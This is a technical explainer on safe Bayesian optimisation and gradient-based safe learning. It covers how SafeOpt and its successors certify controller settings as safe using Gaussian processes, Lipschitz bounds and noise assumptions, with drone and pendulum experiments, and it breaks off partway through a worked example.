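# Safe Bayesian optimisation and gradient-based safe learning

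## The safe learning problem and the tools it needs

Safe optimisation means improving a real system's settings by trying them out, when some settings would cause harm and nobody knows exactly which beforehand. For example, an engineer tuning a robot's controller must not break the robot. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers a physician who must find the electrical stimulation that best helps a patient with an injured spinal cord, without causing pain. Both have to learn about the best setting and the safety limits as they search, without crossing those limits.

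Two families of algorithms address the problem. Safe Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the limits and tries only settings that the model certifies as safe. Gradient-based safe learning moves in steps short enough to keep each new setting within the limits.

### A drone that must not crash

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The controller had two adjustable numbers, called gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to position errors and how strongly it damped its own speed. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre while overhead cameras tracked it. The team could not calculate the best gains because the drone's on-board controller was proprietary and they had no model of it.

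The team used a grid of 10,000 gain pairs between −0.6 and 0.1, deliberately including positive gains, which are certain to crash the drone. They started from one pair, (−0.4, −0.4), that they knew flew badly but stably. Over 30 flights, the algorithm found a smooth and fast controller and never tried a pair below the safety threshold.

"Safe" in that experiment meant only that the drone did not perform much worse than at the start. This turned out to be a poor stand-in. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, repeated the exercise with a more elaborate controller, and the search ended in a serious crash: aggressive settings can score well on tracking and still amplify sensor noise until the drone falls. So they added a separate limit. The drone's peak angular velocity, a sign of oscillation, had to stay at or below 0.5 radians per second.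 The distance from that limit is the slack:

s(x) = 0.5 − (peak angular velocity when flying with setting x)

A flight that peaks at 0.42 has a slack of 0.08, and one that peaks at 0.55 has a slack of −0.05 and is unsafe. The manoeuvre is hard to fly with a peak below 0.4 radians per second, so the slack was typically under 0.1 and the search had little room to expand. With the extra limit, the search stopped expanding before it broke either constraint.

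In general form, the problem is to

minimise f(x) subject to s_i(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m,

where x is a list of d parameters, f is the objective (for the drone, the tracking error) and each s_i is one slack. A setting is safe when every slack is zero or more. One trial of a setting on the real system is a query. It returns noisy measurements: the true f(x) and s_i(x), each plus a random error. On the drone, much of that error came from small differences in where the flight began.

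The safety demand applies to the queries themselves:

Pr( s_i(x_t) ≥ 0 for every limit i and every query t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ a small number that the user picks. The probability covers the whole search at once, which is much stricter than the same figure for each query. If each of 30 flights carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be about 26%.

### When the limits have to hold

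Many optimisation methods handle unknown limits without meeting this demand. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) distinguish constrained from safe Bayesian optimisation by whether the limits must hold during the search. A constrained method may break them any number of times, as long as its final answer respects them. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) makes the same distinction for biological manufacturing. A common constrained method scores each candidate by multiplying its expected improvement by its probability of satisfying the limits. A candidate with a 40% chance of breaking the limits can still get the highest score if its expected improvement is large enough, so the method is sensible in a simulator but reckless on a drone.

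Whether this matters depends on the consequences of a violation. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish feasibility constraints, whose violation yields a useless result, from safety constraints, whose violation breaks equipment or kills someone. They also describe problems in which the search must end once it has used up a budget of failures. The strict demand above corresponds to a budget of zero.

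Another compromise limits the share of unsafe trials. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, require only that the fraction of queries with negative slack not exceed a chosen rate α. Their algorithm becomes more cautious after violations and less cautious when there are few. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, give the example of a blood-pressure trial with α = 0.01, in which the new treatment may fall short of standard care by more than a set tolerance for 1% of the patients. The relaxation is attractive because the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues holds whatever the shape of the slack function. Their method can learn where the limit lies by sometimes crossing it, whereas a search that may never cross the limit needs assumptions to infer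 it from one side.

### Why a safe start and an assumption are unavoidable

Sui and colleagues call the problem hopeless if nothing is known about the function. One of two reasons is that the first query comes before any data, so it may be unsafe unless a setting is already known to be safe. Every algorithm in either family therefore starts from an initial safe set, which may contain only one setting. In robotics this requirement is usually easy to meet, because engineers can often use simulation or experience to find a controller that performs poorly but works.

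The other reason concerns every later query. Suppose a search has measured the slack without error at a hundred settings and found it positive at each. Infinitely many functions match all hundred values but fall below zero right next to one of those settings. However much data the search collects, ruling out such functions requires an assumption about how fast the slack can change.

The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, a number for which

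|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of settings, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. Take a setting with slack 0.6 and let L = 2. Moving a distance r away can cost at most 2r of slack, so at least 0.6 − 2r remains, which is zero or more as long as r ≤ 0.3. One measurement has certified every setting within 0.3, in all directions, with no further trial. If the measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1, the search can count on a slack of only 0.5, and the radius shrinks to 0.25. A query near the edge of the certified region then certifies settings beyond it, and in this way the safe set grows outward from the start. It can stall before covering every safe setting, for instance at a band of unsafe settings too wide for the certificates to cross.

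Both the safety and the speed of the search depend on L. If the user sets it to 4 out of caution, the radius halves to 0.15 and the search needs more queries to cover the same ground. If the user sets it to 2 and the true value is 3, a setting at distance 0.3 may have a slack of −0.3 even though it was classed as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proves that a correct upper bound on L, together with a known bound on the noise, is enough to keep every query safe with certainty, not just with high probability. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests getting such a bound from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues caution that this is not trivial in practice.

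### Gaussian processes and ordinary Bayesian optimisation

A Lipschitz constant gives a worst-case bound on how much an unknown function can change between measurements. A Gaussian process provides more information by predicting the function's value at every setting, tried or untried, with an uncertainty for each prediction. This statistical model treats the function's values at different settings as random variables with a joint bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

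The kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the model relates the values at two settings, x and x′. With the usual kernels, this relation weakens with distance at a rate set by a length-scale. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a kernel from the widely used Matérn family, with a length-scale of 0.05. This kernel assumes that the function has a slope everywhere but allows the slope to change abruptly. With these choices, the performance of two controllers whose gains differ by 0.05 has a correlation of about 0.48. At a difference of 0.1, the correlation is about 0.14, so a flight gives little information about controllers that far away.

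After n queries with measurements y, and with a prior guess of zero everywhere, the prediction μ(x) and the uncertainty σ(x) are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between pairs of tried settings, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tried setting, v is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements. The uncertainty starts at its prior level and falls the more x resembles settings already tried.

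A single measurement shows the effect. Let the prior variance be 1 and the noise variance 0.01, and suppose one query returned 0.6:

| Kernel value between x and the tried setting | Prediction μ(x) | Uncertainty σ(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the same setting) | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 (close by) | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 (far away) | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Far from the data, the model's prediction returns to the prior mean, and its uncertainty is almost as large as before the query. A confidence bound, μ(x) ± βσ(x), combines the predicted mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) into a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Direct methods for computing the mean and standard deviation take time proportional to the cube of the number of queries.

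Ordinary Bayesian optimisation begins with a few trials, often at random settings, and fits a Gaussian process to the objective. An acquisition function then scores each candidate setting by how useful a trial there would be. The algorithm tries the setting with the best score, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats until the trial budget runs out. One simple rule for minimisation picks the setting with the smallest μ(x) − βσ(x), which favours settings where the predicted objective value μ(x) is low or the uncertainty σ(x) is high. Searching for the best score takes only computation, so the method suits systems where trials are slow or expensive. Stenger and colleagues say that typical controller problems have fewer than ten parameters, for which tens of experiments may suffice.

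Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is dangerous because it tends to choose settings where the model is uncertain. On the drone's grid, it would have started with gains of (0.1, 0.1), where the model's uncertainty was largest, and those gains make the controller unstable. SafeOpt, the algorithm by Sui and colleagues that the drone experiments built on, chooses only from settings certified as safe.

### Gradient steps and what they measure

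The other family starts from gradient descent. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of f, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. A gradient step moves the opposite way:

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t g_t,

where g_t is an estimate of the gradient and γ_t sets the length of the step. In a safe method, γ_t has to be small enough that the slacks at x_{t+1} remain positive.

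How the algorithm obtains g_t depends on the feedback. With first-order feedback, each query returns noisy gradients as well as noisy values. With zeroth-order feedback, it returns only noisy values, which is all a test flight normally provides. The algorithm must then estimate the gradient from differences, for example by changing each parameter in turn by a small amount h and dividing the change in f by h. This takes d + 1 queries per gradient, all of which must be safe. Noise affects the estimate more when h is small. If each measurement has a random error of 0.01, the estimated slope has an error of about 0.14 when h = 0.1 and about 1.4 when h = 0.01. A larger h reduces this error but gives the average slope over a wider interval, where the slope may vary.

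How much it may have changed is the business of the smoothness constant M, which bounds how fast the gradient can vary from one setting to another. For a slack it implies

s(x′) ≥ s(x) + ∇s(x)·(x′ − x) − (M/2)‖x′ − x‖².

In the earlier setting with slack 0.6, let M = 2. If the slack initially falls at a rate of 1 in the direction of travel, at least 0.6 − r − r² remains after a distance r, so steps up to about 0.42 are safe. In a direction where the slack is initially level, steps up to about 0.77 are safe. The Lipschitz bound with L = 2 allowed steps of only 0.3 in any direction, because it is based on the steepest possible fall.

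For this reason, Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, base the step length of their algorithm LB-SGD on M. They add that L often depends on the size of the region. For example, the slack 1 − x² gets steeper as x moves away from zero, but its gradient changes at the same rate everywhere. M can also be hard to know, and setting it too low removes the guarantee, just as setting L too low does.

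### What counts as a solution

A gradient method uses only the local slope, so its guarantees depend on the shape of the problem. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. When f is convex and every slack is concave (the negative of a convex function), any local optimum is also a global optimum. A strongly convex objective curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, which speeds up the search. Non-convex problems can have several local optima, and a gradient method may converge to one that is not the best overall.

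For non-convex problems, theorists therefore ask for something weaker than the best setting: a point where the first-order conditions for a constrained local optimum hold approximately. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, KKT for short. In the version of Usmanova and colleagues, a setting x is an ε-KKT point if there are numbers λ_i, one per limit, such that

- λ_i ≥ 0 and s_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i;
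- λ_i s_i(x) ≤ ε for every i;
- ‖∇f(x) − Σ λ_i ∇s_i(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Each λ_i measures how strongly limit i prevents further improvement. The middle condition keeps λ_i close to zero when limit i has plenty of slack. The last condition requires the slopes of the limits, weighted by the λ_i, to nearly cancel the slope of the objective. For example, when minimising f(x) = x subject to x − 1 ≥ 0, the best setting is x = 1. At x = 1.01 the slack is 0.01, and with λ = 1 the slopes cancel exactly, so 1.01 is an ε-KKT point for ε = 0.01. The conditions use slopes but not curvature, so some points that satisfy them are not local optima.

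Sample complexity is the number of queries an algorithm needs to reach accuracy ε. If it is proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of parameters, doubling d doubles the queries and halving ε quadruples them. Sample complexities are comparable only if ε means the same thing in each, and its meaning often differs between Bayesian and gradient-based methods. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that their version of SafeOpt comes within ε of the best value safely reachable from the start. For non-convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues prove that LB-SGD reaches an ε-KKT point, where the objective value may be far worse than the best safely reachable one.

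### A map of the region or a look at the ground nearby

The guarantees differ because the algorithms use their data differently. Safe Bayesian optimisation keeps every past query and uses them all to model the whole region. An early flight still informs the choice of the thirtieth, and the next query can be anywhere in the safe set, including on the far side of a hill in the objective. However, the user must choose a kernel that suits the unknown functions, and the computation grows with each query.

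A gradient method uses measurements at or near the current setting. It doesn't need a model of the functions elsewhere, only constants such as M that limit how the functions can change, and each update takes little computation even with many parameters. But it estimates slopes by querying nearly identical settings, which Berkenkamp and colleagues regard as a poor use of data on a real robot, and its measurements can't show whether there is a better local minimum elsewhere.

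## How a Gaussian process certifies that a parameter is safe

SafeOpt accepts a setting when the lower end of the confidence bound on its slack is at least zero:

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0.

If there are several limits, every slack has to pass this test. Suppose the model predicts a slack of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The lower bound is 0.3 with β = 2, so the setting passes, but −0.1 with β = 6, so it fails.

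The choice of β can also determine whether the search expands beyond its initial safe set. In the earlier example, a single query returned a slack of 0.6. With β = 2, the test certifies settings whose kernel value with the tried setting is above about 0.96, which under the drone's kernel means gains within about 0.009 of the tried pair. With β = 6, even the tried setting narrowly fails, with a lower bound of −0.003, so the search is limited to its initial safe set.

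The original SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, L. It certifies a setting x if some setting already in the safe set has a lower bound of at least L times its distance to x. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L and applied the test above directly. In both versions, a β that is too small lets unsafe settings into the safe set.

### Why a 95% interval is not enough

If the Gaussian process is a correct model, the interval for β = 2, μ(x) ± 2σ(x), contains the true slack at any one setting picked in advance with a probability of about 95%. That probability doesn't cover the whole search, which computes a bound for every setting on its grid and then chooses among those that pass, so an error at any setting can lead to an unsafe trial. Even with a correct model, the true slack lies below μ − 2σ at 2.3% of settings on average, or about 230 of the drone's 10,000 gain pairs. Many of these errors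 are harmless because the setting is safe anyway or fails the test anyway, but one harmful error is enough to crash the drone.

An error in a confidence bound also persists, because SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones and never removes a setting from the safe set. A wrong bound after the fifth query can therefore add an unsafe setting to the safe set, which the algorithm then tries at the twenty-fifth query.

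There is a further problem with what the 95% means. It is a probability over functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process, but the drone has only one slack function. That function is fixed, and only the measurement noise is random. A safety guarantee for this drone therefore needs a statement about its own slack function:

Pr( |s(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x) for every setting x and every number of queries n ) ≥ 1 − δ,

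where the probability is over the noise alone. If the statement holds, then with probability 1 − δ every certified setting is safe, and it doesn't matter how the algorithm chooses among them.

### The norm bound and the noise term

No value of β can satisfy this for every possible function, so the guarantee again needs an assumption about the slack. The usual one is a bound on its RKHS norm. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that a kernel generates. Its basic members are weighted sums of kernel bumps,

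s(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i), with norm ‖s‖ = √( Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) ),

and the rest are limits of such sums. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. The norm also limits how much the function can change:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ ‖s‖ · √( 2(1 − k(x, x′)) ).

For example, a slack that falls from 1 to −1 between two settings must have a norm of at least about 1.5 if their kernel value is 0.1, and at least about 4.5 if it is 0.9. So a large norm means the function can change a lot between settings that are similar under the kernel.

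Now assume that ‖s‖ ≤ B. The bound that most analyses of SafeOpt use is due to Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* gives it in this form, rewritten here for the bound after n queries:

β_n = B + R √( 2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

R is the noise level. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The formula also requires the model's own noise variance v to be at least 1.

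The two parts of β come from two sources of error. Each measurement behind the prediction μ(x) is a true slack plus noise. Without the noise, the prediction would miss s(x) by at most Bσ(x), for any function whose norm is at most B. The noise adds an error of at most

σ(x) · √( εᵀK(K + vI)⁻¹ε / v ),

where ε lists the n random errors. The expression under the square root does not contain x. Bounding this single number therefore covers every setting at once, however fine the grid.

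The bound still has to hold for every n, so the proof constructs a supermartingale from the errors. This is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. If it is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The argument remains valid when each query depends on earlier noise, as it does here because the algorithm uses past measurements to choose the next query.

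The information gain γ_n enters because varied queries give the noise more independent ways to distort the prediction. It is awkward to calculate, since it requires a maximum over all possible sets of n settings. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a quantity that the algorithm can compute from the settings it has actually tried. A slightly sharper version, which follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, is

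β_n = B + (R/√v) √( ln det(I + K/v) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

This version also works for v below 1. The following values of β are for R = 0.1, v = 0.01 and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1:

| Queries so far | B | δ | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.001 | 6.3 |
| 10, all at one setting | 2 | 0.01 | 6.0 |
| 10, too far apart to be related | 2 | 0.01 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 13.7 |

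Making δ ten times smaller increases β only slightly. Spreading out the queries increases β more, although each query also reduces σ nearby. Any increase in B raises β by the same amount, and with noise-free measurements β equals B. When several limits apply, the user can divide δ among them to keep the total risk below δ.

### Constants in place of the formula

In the examples above, the rigorous β is roughly three to seven times the familiar value of 2. Fiedler and colleagues explain that the earlier bounds were so wide that practitioners replaced them with rules of thumb. The bound in the original SafeOpt analysis was even wider. As Zhang and colleagues state it, its noise term is nearly three times the one in Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound.

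According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, every implementation of SafeOpt known by 2024 used a heuristic, usually a constant β, such as 2 in the drone flights and 3 or 4 in some other work. Stenger and colleagues also report that most practical applications fix β, for example at 2 or 3. These searches often went well, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because its conditions did not hold.

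*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measured the risk on 100 random functions of one parameter, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function, it simulated 10,000 noisy data sets, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each, and checked whether the whole function lay within μ ± 2σ. On average, the function left these bounds for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The number of failures varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

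A failed interval does not always lead to an unsafe query, so the paper also ran the full search 10,000 times on each function. It compared β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, which is SafeOpt with β calculated from the last formula above. Real-β-SafeOpt needs a value for B, and the experiment tried three:

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
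| Runs with an unsafe query, all functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with an unsafe query, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs in which the search never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance, relative to the optimum | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

The paper's counts of 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 with β = 2 and 1,338 with B = 2.5 are for the worst of the 100 functions, and the averages are much lower. But a user with one machine cannot know whether its slack is closer to that of the average function or the worst one.

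With the correct B there were no violations, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling B raised that share to two thirds. The bound is also more conservative than it has to be. On the worst function, with δ = 0.01, the guarantee allowed about 100 unsafe runs in 10,000, and there were none.

### Why B is so hard to know

The experiment could use the correct B because its functions were synthetic, but an engineer with a real machine does not know the function. The RKHS norm can be written in many ways, some of them intuitive. For many common kernels, it is a kind of energy that counts rapid oscillations more heavily than slow ones. Even so, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* finds no practical case in which anyone has turned ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound on the norm. When Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations, where a rating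 below 4 counted as unsafe, they could not calculate the norm either and set B = 3 in advance.

Measurements can give a lower bound on the norm, as in the example of a slack that falls from 1 to −1, but they can't give an upper bound, because a narrow dip between the measured settings would raise the norm without changing the data. The user can't tune B by trial and error either, since the first unsafe trial may break the machine. Choosing a huge B for safety stops the search, and it is hard to say what "huge" means for a quantity with no physical interpretation.

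The kernel can also be wrong. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* says that assuming the function belongs to the kernel's RKHS is harmless in most cases. The same group is more cautious in its longer paper. With the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, a function can belong to the RKHS for one length-scale and not for another.

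Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a noise-free problem with one parameter, using a length-scale three times too long and setting B to the function's norm under the true kernel. On average, more than 30% of the first 25 queries were unsafe. With the right kernel and a large enough B, none were. A length-scale that is too long makes σ too small at settings far from any measurement, where it most needs to be large.

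Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Wischnewski and co-authors that reported similar trouble in practice, with safety violations caused by the wrong kernel settings in the Gaussian process. Many later studies therefore fix these settings before the search instead of re-estimating them from a handful of trials, and short length-scales are common. This keeps the model from suddenly becoming overconfident, but someone still has to choose the right values for an unknown function. Stenger and colleagues call searches with a heuristic β "cautious", which is fairer than calling them "safe".

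### LoSBO: leave safety to a Lipschitz bound

The remedy in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety test. Its algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), still uses the model to choose the next query, but certifies settings with a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the noise. If a query at x_t returns the measurement y_t, then for any other setting x

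s(x) ≥ s(x_t) − L‖x − x_t‖ ≥ y_t − E − L‖x − x_t‖.

LoSBO admits x when the last expression is at least zero. This condition is the earlier Lipschitz certificate, including its allowance for measurement error. The user can now set β to any value, and change it during the search, because β affects only which certified settings the algorithm tries.

On the 100 functions, LoSBO with β = 2 made no unsafe query. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.90%, against 82.45% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct B. But LoSBO also had a valid L, calculated from the known functions with a small margin. The result therefore shows that LoSBO performs well when given a valid L, which users may not have.

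Unlike B, L has a meaning engineers can reason about, and a sensitivity analysis may give a credible value for it. Estimating L from the search's own data would be circular, since every query used for the estimate must already be safe. If the noise is normally distributed, it has no largest value, so the noise bound E holds only with high probability and the guarantee is no longer certain.

SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best safely reachable setting also does not apply to LoSBO, because the proof assumes that the same Gaussian process bounds both certify settings and direct the search. According to the paper, LoSBO probably explores badly on some contrived functions, though none appeared in the paper's experiments.

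### Sampling the noise

Both β and LoSBO's certificate depend on an assumption about noise. Radar and lidar errors and network delays can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and on many machines the noise also varies with the parameter setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a noise distribution that a computer can sample from. This distribution can have any shape, but the user has to know it.

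Before each bound, their algorithm simulates many noise values and takes the largest as a limit for the real error. With one measured quantity and the paper's settings, this takes 71 simulated values for the first query and 158 for the hundredth. The limit may still fall short of the real error with a probability of up to 10%, and the confidence that it is at least this reliable at every query is 99.9%. The algorithm then inserts these limits into the noise term from the derivation of β. If ē lists the limits for all the queries so far, β is at most

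B + ‖ē‖/√v.

If the limits stay about the same size, the second term grows with the square root of the number of queries.

In a synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the parameter, the standard sub-Gaussian bound led to unsafe queries and the new bound did not. But the test mainly shows the danger of a badly wrong R, because the standard method was given R = 0.00001 while the scale of the actual noise was a fifth of the parameter's value.

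The method also doesn't solve the harder problem of choosing B, which is still in the formula. The synthetic functions had a norm of 1 by construction. The norm was unknown for a simulated robot arm, but the experiment used 1 there too, and the search made 200 trials without a violation.

### Estimating the norm, or sampling whole functions

Some methods estimate an unknown B while the search runs. *PACSBO* (2024) lets the estimate differ between regions, so that a rough patch does not force caution everywhere. It still assumes that the slack belongs to the kernel's RKHS. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give statistical guarantees for their estimate, prove that the resulting search is safe and apply it to a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) checks an error bound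 based on an estimated norm for a function interpolated from 50 data points, compared with only 30 in the drone's entire search.

Data alone cannot bound the norm from above, so such a guarantee needs another source of information. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) note that existing estimates are either heuristic or come with guarantees that hold only on average over a random population of functions, a criticism that also applies to their own group's earlier methods. The original theorem covers every function with norm up to B. Using an estimated norm replaces the known B with an assumption that the real slack is typical of that population.

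Their own method makes this assumption explicit and does not use the norm. The user specifies a random model that generates whole functions. The algorithm draws many functions from it, subtracts simulated noise from the measurements, and adjusts each function to fit the result. At every setting, the smallest and largest values among these functions become the lower and upper bounds, and a setting counts as safe if its lower bound is at or above the safety threshold. The functions can have jumps, which the usual kernels handle badly.

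In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard calculation required 21,338 functions. Only a few of these determine the bounds, and a method that counts those few needed to draw only 1,877 functions in total.

The group tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, which is mounted on a rotating arm. They tuned two controller gains over 20 trials, with limits of 90 degrees on the arm's angle and 45 degrees on the pendulum's. Neither angle exceeded its limit in any trial, and the pendulum swung much less at the end than at the start.

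The guarantee behind this result is weak. It applies to each trial separately and, with the settings used, gives only a 90% probability of safety, with 99.9% confidence. If 20 trials each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 88%. The absence of failures is therefore due more to how well the pendulum and the model behaved than to the theorem. The guarantee also depends on the random model being right, and the paper leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work.

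### Correcting β after violations

SAFE-BOCP, the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, allows a fraction α of queries to be unsafe. Its guarantee doesn't require a norm bound, a Lipschitz constant or a correct kernel. It relies instead on online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's uncertainty using its past errors.

In the noise-free version, the algorithm determines β from a running score, which rises after each unsafe query and falls after each safe one. When the score is 0 or below, β is 0 and the test uses the prediction with no margin for uncertainty. When the score is 0.95, β is about 2. When the score is 1 or above, β is infinite and only the initial safe set passes the test.

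With 50 queries, α = 0.3, the paper's update rate of 2 and a starting score of 0, an unsafe query adds about 1.45 to the score and a safe one subtracts about 0.55. If the score is 0.9 when an unsafe query occurs, it rises to 2.35. The next three queries must then come from the initial safe set, which brings the score back below 1. The algorithm cannot exceed its allowance of unsafe queries, however poor the model, because it returns to settings known to be safe.

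When measurements are noisy, an unsafe setting may look safe, so the algorithm counts a query as safe only if the measured slack exceeds an extra margin. Calculating this margin requires a known bound on the probability of large errors. For 25 queries, δ = 0.1 and normal noise, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. With this margin, the fraction of unsafe queries is at most α with probability 1 − δ.

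In the test with the wrong length-scale, where more than 30% of SafeOpt's first 25 queries were unsafe, SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% target throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. With the correct kernel and a valid B, SAFE-BOCP offered much less benefit. It reached 84.5% of the best value with α = 0.1, while SafeOpt reached about 83% without any violations.

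The allowed violation rate, α, is hard to accept for short searches on fragile equipment. In a search of 30 flights, α = 0.1 permits three crashes. An α below 1/30 permits none, but the method's guarantee does not hold for an α that small, because the algorithm has to observe a violation before it can correct for one. The method suits problems where a violation is unpleasant but tolerable, such as recommending a film that the viewer dislikes.

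## How SafeOpt and its successors choose the next parameter

A safe set usually contains many settings, and the algorithm can try only one at a time. A trial may show how good a setting is, or that settings just outside the safe set are also safe. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that could be useful in either way and tries the one whose value is most uncertain. Its successors mostly keep the safety test and change how they choose the next setting.

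### One round of SafeOpt

In the original algorithm by Sui and colleagues, one measured quantity is both the objective and the limit. A film rating, for example, should be as high as possible and must never fall below a threshold. The slack s(x) is then the rating minus the threshold, and f(x) = −s(x), so the best setting is the one with the most slack. The algorithm works on a finite grid of settings and repeats five steps:

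1. **Update the bounds.** Refit the Gaussian process, compute μ(x) ± βσ(x) at every setting and keep only the part that overlaps with the earlier intervals. Call the ends of the resulting interval ℓ(x) and u(x).
2. **Compute the safe set S.** A setting x′ is in S if some setting x from the previous safe set has ℓ(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0.
3. **Mark the possible optima.** These are the safe settings whose u(x) is at least as high as the largest ℓ in S. Any other safe setting is worse than the one with the largest ℓ, even if that one turns out as badly as its bounds allow.
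4. **Mark the expanders.** A safe setting x is an expander if u(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for at least one x′ outside S. In other words, S would grow if the slack at x were as high as its bounds allow.
5. **Query** the possible optimum or expander with the widest interval, u(x) − ℓ(x).

SafeOpt ignores the remaining safe settings, however uncertain they are, because they cannot be the best setting or enlarge the safe set. When the search ends, it recommends the setting with the highest lower confidence bound ℓ.

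Expanders distinguish SafeOpt from ordinary Bayesian optimisation restricted to a safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with that simpler rule, which always queries the safe setting with the highest u(x), on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid. After 100 queries, SafeOpt had on average come closer to the best reachable value. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it did not try poor settings at the edge of the safe set, even when better settings lay beyond them.

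### Three rounds on a dial

Suppose a machine has one dial with settings numbered from 0 upwards. The search starts at setting 4, where the slack is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume noise-free measurements, β = 2, and a kernel value of 0.98ʲ for two settings j steps apart. With this kernel, a prediction depends only on the nearest tried setting on each side.

The example uses the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which needs no Lipschitz constant. A setting is in S if ℓ(x) ≥ 0. To check whether x is an expander, the algorithm adds an imaginary measurement of u(x) at x to the data and looks for any new setting that would then pass the safety test.

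At j steps beyond the last tried setting, whose slack is y, the bounds are

0.98ʲ · y ± 2√(1 − 0.98²ʲ).

Two steps from setting 4, the lower and upper bounds are 0.02 and 1.13, so settings 2 and 6 pass. Three steps away, the lower bound is −0.11, so settings 1 and 7 fail. The safe set therefore starts as settings 2 to 6.

| Round | Safe set | Possible optima | Expanders | Query | Measured slack |
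| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2–9 | 2, 3, 5–9 | 2, 3, 7–9 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2–9 | 2, 3, 5–7 | 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

In round 1, settings 2 and 6 have equally wide intervals, and the algorithm happens to take 6. The result of 0.8 certifies three more settings as safe, up to 9. It also rules out setting 4 as the optimum, because setting 4 has a slack of only 0.6.

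Setting 9 now has the widest interval, from 0.08 to 1.43. Its measured slack is 0.3, which is too little to certify setting 10. The query still helps the optimisation because it lowers the upper bound at setting 8 to 0.79. That is below the 0.8 already measured at setting 6, so setting 8 can't be the best.

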